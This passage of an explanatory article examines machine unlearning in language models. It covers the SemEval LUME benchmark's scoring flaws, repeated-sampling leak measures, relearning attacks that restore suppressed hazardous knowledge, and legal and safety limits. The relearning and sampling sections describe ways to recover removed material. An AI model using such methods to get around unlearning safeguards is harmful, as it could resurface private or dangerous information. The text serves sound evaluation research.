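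The argument holds for a commercial model pretrained on the disputed document, but not for most of this benchmark. The organisers kept the final data private to prevent anyone from fine-tuning the original OLMo on the retain set alone as a shortcut. That same fine-tuning would produce a proper reference for Tasks 1 and 2, with about half the compute needed to make the target model. TOFU, an earlier benchmark about fictitious authors, uses a reference of this kind.

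The organisers in fact built one. In the final version of the LUME paper, from November 2025, Ramakrishna and colleagues report on a model that they fine-tuned only on the retain set and have since released. It recited the retained documents perfectly. On the forget set it answered no questions correctly, but its continuations had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.2 with the true text, because it made sensible guesses that reused names and other words from the prompt. (The zero is a little surprising, given how predictable the invented people's email addresses are.)

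The forget score is one minus the overlap, so an overlap of 0.2 gives a score of 0.8. The winning entry scored between 0.963 and 0.986, so it reproduced far less of the forgotten text than a model never trained on it. By the benchmark's own definition of success, the entry earned the points above 0.8 by over-unlearning. If the model never trained on the text had an overlap of about 0.2 in each of the three tasks, its task aggregate would be 0.941. ZJUKLAB's entry scored 0.944, despite imperfect recall of the retain set.

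The Wikipedia biographies are a harder case. They come from Dolma, OLMo's own training corpus, so even a model fine-tuned only on the retain set was probably pretrained on the biographies to be forgotten. Xu and colleagues say the same in their task description, but later write that the Wikipedia texts postdate OLMo's training. The Dolma account is more credible because it comes from the organisers, who assembled the data. An exact reference for Task 3 would therefore require new pretraining. However, the retain-only model answered none of the forget-set questions, which suggests that pretraining left little trace of the biographies, so the model is probably a good stand-in for Task 3 as well.

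### Where the AUC should have landed

The organisers assumed in their formula that a model with no trace of the forget set would have an AUC of 0.5. That is true only if the members and non-members are equally easy to predict. Xu and colleagues ran the test on the original OLMo, before any fine-tuning, and got 0.46. The forget-set biographies were slightly harder to predict than the non-members, so a model that had lost all effects of fine-tuning should also score near 0.46.

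Such a model would have an MIA score of 0.92. To gain the remaining 0.08, a team would have to leave a trace of the forgotten biographies, so that they were slightly more predictable than they were to the original OLMo. The effect is small and may be partly due to chance. If the true AUC were 0.5, a test with 100 texts in each group would give a result at least this far from 0.5 about a third of the time.

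If Dolma had contained the members but not the non-members, OLMo's AUC should have been slightly above 0.5. It was below 0.5, so it gives no sign of this. Dolma may have contained both groups. The first version of the LUME paper describes the non-members as "not exposed to the model", but the final version says only that the fine-tuned model had not seen them.

*MUSE* (2024) avoids the assumption by comparing the AUC with that of a retrained model. *EvoMU* (2026) gives its formula as

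PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) ÷ AUC of retrained model

The best value is 0, and the sign shows the direction of the failure. With 0.46 as the reference, an AUC of 0.976 gives +1.12 and an AUC of 0.024 gives −0.95, so the two readings of ZJUKLAB's result would get different scores. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also compares with a retrained model and averages over four attacks, but it uses the absolute difference, which again hides the direction.

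The retrained reference, which represents true removal, would have earned a final score of roughly 0.785 in the competition, based on a task aggregate of 0.941, an MIA score of 0.92 and the target model's MMLU accuracy of 0.494. ZJUKLAB's merged model scored higher, with 0.806 on the public data, even though it answered some questions with "6 6 6".

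## Later tests, and unlearning as a privacy or safety tool (2025–2026)

The competition had little direct follow-up. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists the SemEval task as the only use of LUME. Researchers ran most later tests on three other benchmarks, so the results are evidence about the kinds of methods the teams used, not about the models the teams produced.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Where the model learned it | Papers using it, by the survey's count |
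|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Fine-tuning | 31 |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | General training | 17 |
| MUSE | News articles, Harry Potter books | Fine-tuning | 10 |
| LUME | Stories and biographies | Fine-tuning | SemEval task only |

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, differs from the other tests in where the model's knowledge comes from. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) points out that nobody fine-tunes the hazardous material into the model first, so whatever the model knows comes from its general training, including pretraining.

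### Asking the same question many times

Most unlearning tests use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable next word and so gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. Chatbots usually pick the next word at random, favoring more probable words. Their answers vary, so a user who doesn't get the answer they want can ask again. A greedy test will normally miss an answer that the model gives one time in 20.

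Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed a measure that allows for repeated attempts. Mingyi Hong, one of the SemEval co-organisers, is among them. Let S be a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the forgotten information an answer reveals. For k independently sampled answers to one question,

leak@k = expected value of max(S₁, S₂, …, S_k)

This is the expected worst leak among k answers. If an answer either leaks or doesn't, and leaks with probability p, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that leaks in 5% of its answers has a leak@64 of 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%.

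A high value doesn't by itself show that unlearning failed, because a model can also guess. One MUSE question asks which bus route will replace route 666 to Hel, in Poland. Under greedy decoding, the models unlearned with gradient difference and NPO wrote irrelevant text. Among 64 sampled answers, both gave the correct number, 669. But so did the retrained reference, which had never trained on the article. The measure therefore needs that reference as a baseline, and for TOFU Reisizadeh and colleagues provide one:

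| Model (TOFU) | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| Retrained reference | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.653 | 0.835 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.373 | 0.552 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

With a single answer, NPO closes 69% of the gap between the original model and the retrained reference. With 128 answers, it closes only 53%, and gradient difference closes 19%. Tests that look at one answer therefore overstate how well NPO works, though by less than the raw figure of 0.745 suggests, because most of that figure comes from guesses that any model could make.

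Leak rates also vary widely between questions. If every question had NPO's average leak rate of 20.6%, leak@16 would be about 0.97, but the measured value is 0.558. Some questions must leak often and others hardly ever, so people whose details are in the first group may be poorly protected even when the average is low.

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE as a remedy. It repeatedly samples answers from the model during unlearning, adds those that leak to the forget set and trains again. On TOFU it nearly eliminated leaks and slightly improved performance on the retain set. However, its leak@128 of 0.041 is far below the retrained reference's 0.622, so by that standard it over-unlearned. The model avoids correct answers that a model without the data would often give by chance. If a question has only a few plausible answers, an attacker might learn something from the one the model never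 gives.

RULE did less well on MUSE. Its leak@128 was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO, and its retain score was 0.20, compared with 0.32 before unlearning. One possible reason is that TOFU's forget set already consists of the test questions, whereas for MUSE the researchers had to generate training questions from the articles.

On WMDP's biology questions, a model unlearned with NPO leaked no more when the researchers sampled more answers. Its accuracy stayed at 26%, about what guessing would give. But when they added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it over 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish. RMU, which pushes the model's internal states on hazardous text towards a random vector, left the model more usable, but the model leaked more as the number of sampled answers grew.

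These results depend on how freely the model samples. The TOFU figures above come from the least restricted setting. When the researchers limited sampling to the most probable words, which together made up 20% of the total probability, generating more answers barely increased the leak on TOFU. A company that runs its own chatbot can impose such a limit, but anyone who downloads an open model can remove it.

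### Bringing forgotten material back

People often fine-tune a model after its release, and this can restore what unlearning had suppressed, an effect researchers call relearning. The SemEval organisers did not test for it, but Ramakrishna and Hong soon worked on it with Fan, Jia and colleagues in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), which used the WMDP and MUSE benchmarks.

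NPO reduced the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 26%. Briefly training the model further on a small sample of the forget set raised it back to 63%, close to the level before unlearning. A sample that small is unlikely to have taught the model the answers to more than 1,200 questions, so much of the knowledge probably remained in the model after unlearning. On MUSE, exact wording came back more readily than knowledge of the contents.

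The defence they propose adapts sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Ordinary unlearning looks for parameters θ at which the forget loss is low. SAM looks for parameters at which the loss remains low after the worst small change δ:

loss = max over small δ of forget loss(θ + δ) + λ × retain loss(θ)

Here λ sets the weight of the retain set. If all nearby versions of the model have also forgotten the material, retraining has to change the parameters more to bring it back. SAM slowed relearning but didn't stop it. Accuracy after the two strongest attacks rose to 41% and 55%, compared with 63% without SAM, and MMLU accuracy was slightly lower, at 0.42 instead of 0.44.

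Later training can bring back forgotten facts even if it doesn't contain them. *Not All Change Is Damage* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on questions about some fictional authors brought back the names of others, because the questions had the same form. A customer who adapts a model for a harmless purpose could undo a deletion without knowing it.

Li and colleagues also found a flaw in how researchers judge defences. A model may resist relearning only because it has become worse at learning anything. Some defences check that the model keeps its abilities only before further training, so a model that barely responds to training could pass. Li and colleagues train the model against a simulated relearning update, apply the same update to an undefended copy, and keep the two models' predictions on retained data close together. This leaves room for useful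 changes that the update makes in both. When they used a copy that had not received the update, relearning stayed similarly low, but accuracy on new tasks fell below that of the undefended model. On TOFU and on FaithUn, a benchmark of real-world facts, the version with matched updates cut relearning by about 30 percentage points when the model was trained on forgotten material and by about 10 when it was trained on harmless data, while accuracy on new tasks rose by 3.5 points.

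Relearning requires changing the model's parameters, so it is mainly a problem for open models and for companies that let customers fine-tune their models. It is less of a problem for a chatbot that people can only talk to.

### Similar scores, different internal changes

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, looked for differences that test scores conceal. They ran 12 methods on four models, using WMDP, TOFU and MUSE, and measured how much each parameter affects the model's loss on a set of texts. For parameter i, this sensitivity is

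Fᵢ = average over the texts of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

They compared the sensitivities before and after unlearning:

internal change = ‖F before − F after‖ ÷ ‖F before‖

A targeted method should change this a lot for the forget set and little for anything else. To check, they also used general text from Wikipedia and material from the same field as the forget set that the model should keep. The table gives some results for WMDP on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two columns show the percentage of original accuracy that the model lost.

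| Method | Accuracy lost, forget set | Accuracy lost, same field | Internal change, forget set | Internal change, same field | Internal change, general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| NPO | 29.4% | 16.4% | 6.1% | 12.2% | 1.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 55.1% | 57.4% | 4.2% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Gradient difference | 55.1% | 59.0% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% |

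RMU, its adaptive variant and gradient ascent all removed roughly half the original accuracy on the forget set, but their other effects differed. RMU's changes were slightly concentrated on the target, the adaptive variant's were spread evenly across the field, and gradient ascent affected general text most. When Ataee and Triantafillou tried to reverse the unlearning, accuracy rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for the adaptive variant. It barely recovered for gradient ascent and gradient difference because the model had collapsed, so resistance to relearning can also be a sign of a ruined model.

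A change in sensitivity does not prove that knowledge is gone, and some of the estimates are very noisy (gradient ascent's figure for general text is 15.3%, plus or minus 16.1). Across the 12 methods, the internal measure of how well a method hit its target barely correlated with the measure based on test scores. The same method can also produce different patterns on different models. RMU left almost no internal change on one model, but its changes spread across the field on another.

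Most methods produced almost no internal change on TOFU and the news part of MUSE. Ataee and Triantafillou think removing recently added documents may require little change, but a method that did nothing would give the same result. The same ambiguity would probably arise if TRIAGE were applied to LUME's invented documents, which also entered the model through fine-tuning.

### Deleting a person's data

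Even a perfect method might not satisfy a particular law. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), by Bogen, Cooper and a large group of colleagues in computer science, law and policy, separates two aims that "unlearning" often covers. Removal means that certain data no longer influence the parameters. Suppression means that the model or the system around it no longer outputs certain content, which can happen without removal and isn't guaranteed by it.

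In the familiar case of suppression without removal, a model stops giving an address that its parameters still hold. Removal without suppression can also happen. If a developer retrains a model without one person's medical records, the model has still learned from the records of similar people, and it may correctly infer that person's state of health when a user types in their age and address. Bogen and colleagues give a real example of an image generator that was trained without unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse but could still draw something very like him, because its training data included people's own photographs of the character.

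Someone who objects that a company used their data without consent wants it removed from the model, and suppressing it in the output doesn't fix that. Suppression matters more to someone who is mostly worried about strangers getting their phone number. In the SemEval task, the regurgitation and knowledge scores measured suppression, and only the membership inference attack checked for evidence of removal.

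Bogen and colleagues note that there is still debate over how the GDPR's right to erasure, which has exceptions, applies to trained models. They consider it an extreme reading to require deleting a whole model at one person's request, although regulators have sometimes sought the deletion of entire models as a remedy for improperly collected data. California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90, which is usually enough time to delete data from a database but hardly enough to retrain a large model.

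A 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice also offers a precedent for accepting suppression. Google had to remove certain links from its search results across the EU, by means that would at least "seriously discourage" users there from reaching them, but it did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. The case concerned a search engine, so it is uncertain how far courts would extend it to a language model. If they did, the legal test would be how hard the information is to extract, and attacks such as repeated sampling would become direct evidence of that.

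The SemEval organisers also gave each algorithm an exact list of documents to forget. With a real request, a developer first has to find every text about a person in an enormous dataset and decide whether a passing mention counts. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) add in *FAME* that people often want only some facts deleted, such as contact details but not professional achievements, and that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others. Their benchmark covers 1,000 fictional actors in five languages and can test for the removal of single facts. LUME is only in English, and each invented person's biography is removed or kept as a whole.

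Unlearning requests also keep arriving, and Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have already damaged. They still consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because the target is a specific, identifiable piece of data.

### Removing a dangerous capability

Hopes for unlearning as a safety tool are more ambitious. Bogen and colleagues quote the interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published for the May 2024 Seoul summit, which said unlearning "can help to remove certain undesirable capabilities", including ones that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

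The SemEval task provides almost no evidence that unlearning can remove a capability, because forgetting a document differs from losing a capability. Barez and colleagues rank what a model might unlearn by difficulty. Individual training examples are the easiest, followed by general knowledge spread over many texts, and then knowledge that is harmful only in some contexts. Capabilities are the hardest, since they arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge and skill. A model that has lost every description of a particular software attack may still work out the attack from ordinary programming knowledge, and a developer can't remove that knowledge without making the model useless for programming.

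This also undermines the standard of success. The retrained reference is easy to define for an invented biography, but for a capability someone must first decide which texts to leave out. Bogen and colleagues give the example of school chemistry, which can be used to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Leaving out only texts on toxic molecules would be too narrow, and leaving out all of chemistry would be far too broad. Even then, a user could paste the missing information into the prompt and ask the model to reason about it.

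Barez and colleagues also object that the knowledge developers want to remove is often useful for defence, and that safety measures may depend on some of it. Security professionals need to know how attacks work, and a model that has unlearned how a vulnerability works may fail to detect it in the code it writes.

WMDP comes closer to testing capabilities than LUME does, but its multiple-choice format can give misleading results. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027), due at a conference in February, compared 12 methods on WMDP and also had the models answer in their own words. It found that multiple-choice scores often overstated success and hid damage to the model's writing. It also found that no family of methods was consistently the most robust. Methods such as NPO better resisted relearning from the forgotten material, while methods such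 as RMU better resisted fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

### Partial protection and filtering before training

Suppression can still be useful, because many safety measures work by making harm less likely, and imperfect ones can reinforce each other. Suppose an unlearned model leaks in 5% of its answers, and an output filter (a separate program that checks each answer before the user sees it) misses one leak in ten. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of answers will contain a leak that reaches the user. Over 64 attempts, the filter lowers the chance of at least one such leak from 96% to 27%, and a limit on repeated questions would lower it further. Real failures are unlikely to be fully independent, since unusual wording may defeat both the model and the filter, so the true benefit would be smaller.

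Filters have drawbacks too. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter that blocks a person's address may need to store the address to recognise it. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can also leave the filter out. For hosted systems, Bogen and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators should ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, and not expect perfect results. How demanding that standard is would depend on the tests, since a developer who checked one greedy answer per question would have missed much of what repeated sampling revealed.

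The other option is to leave the data out of training, which avoids hidden traces because the model never learns from the excluded texts. Bogen and colleagues consider this feasible for some material that is dangerous in itself, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But the tools for finding unwanted texts make mistakes, and most of the knowledge behind a dangerous capability also has legitimate uses, which the model could no longer support. Filtering also can't handle the many deletion requests that arrive after the model is in use.
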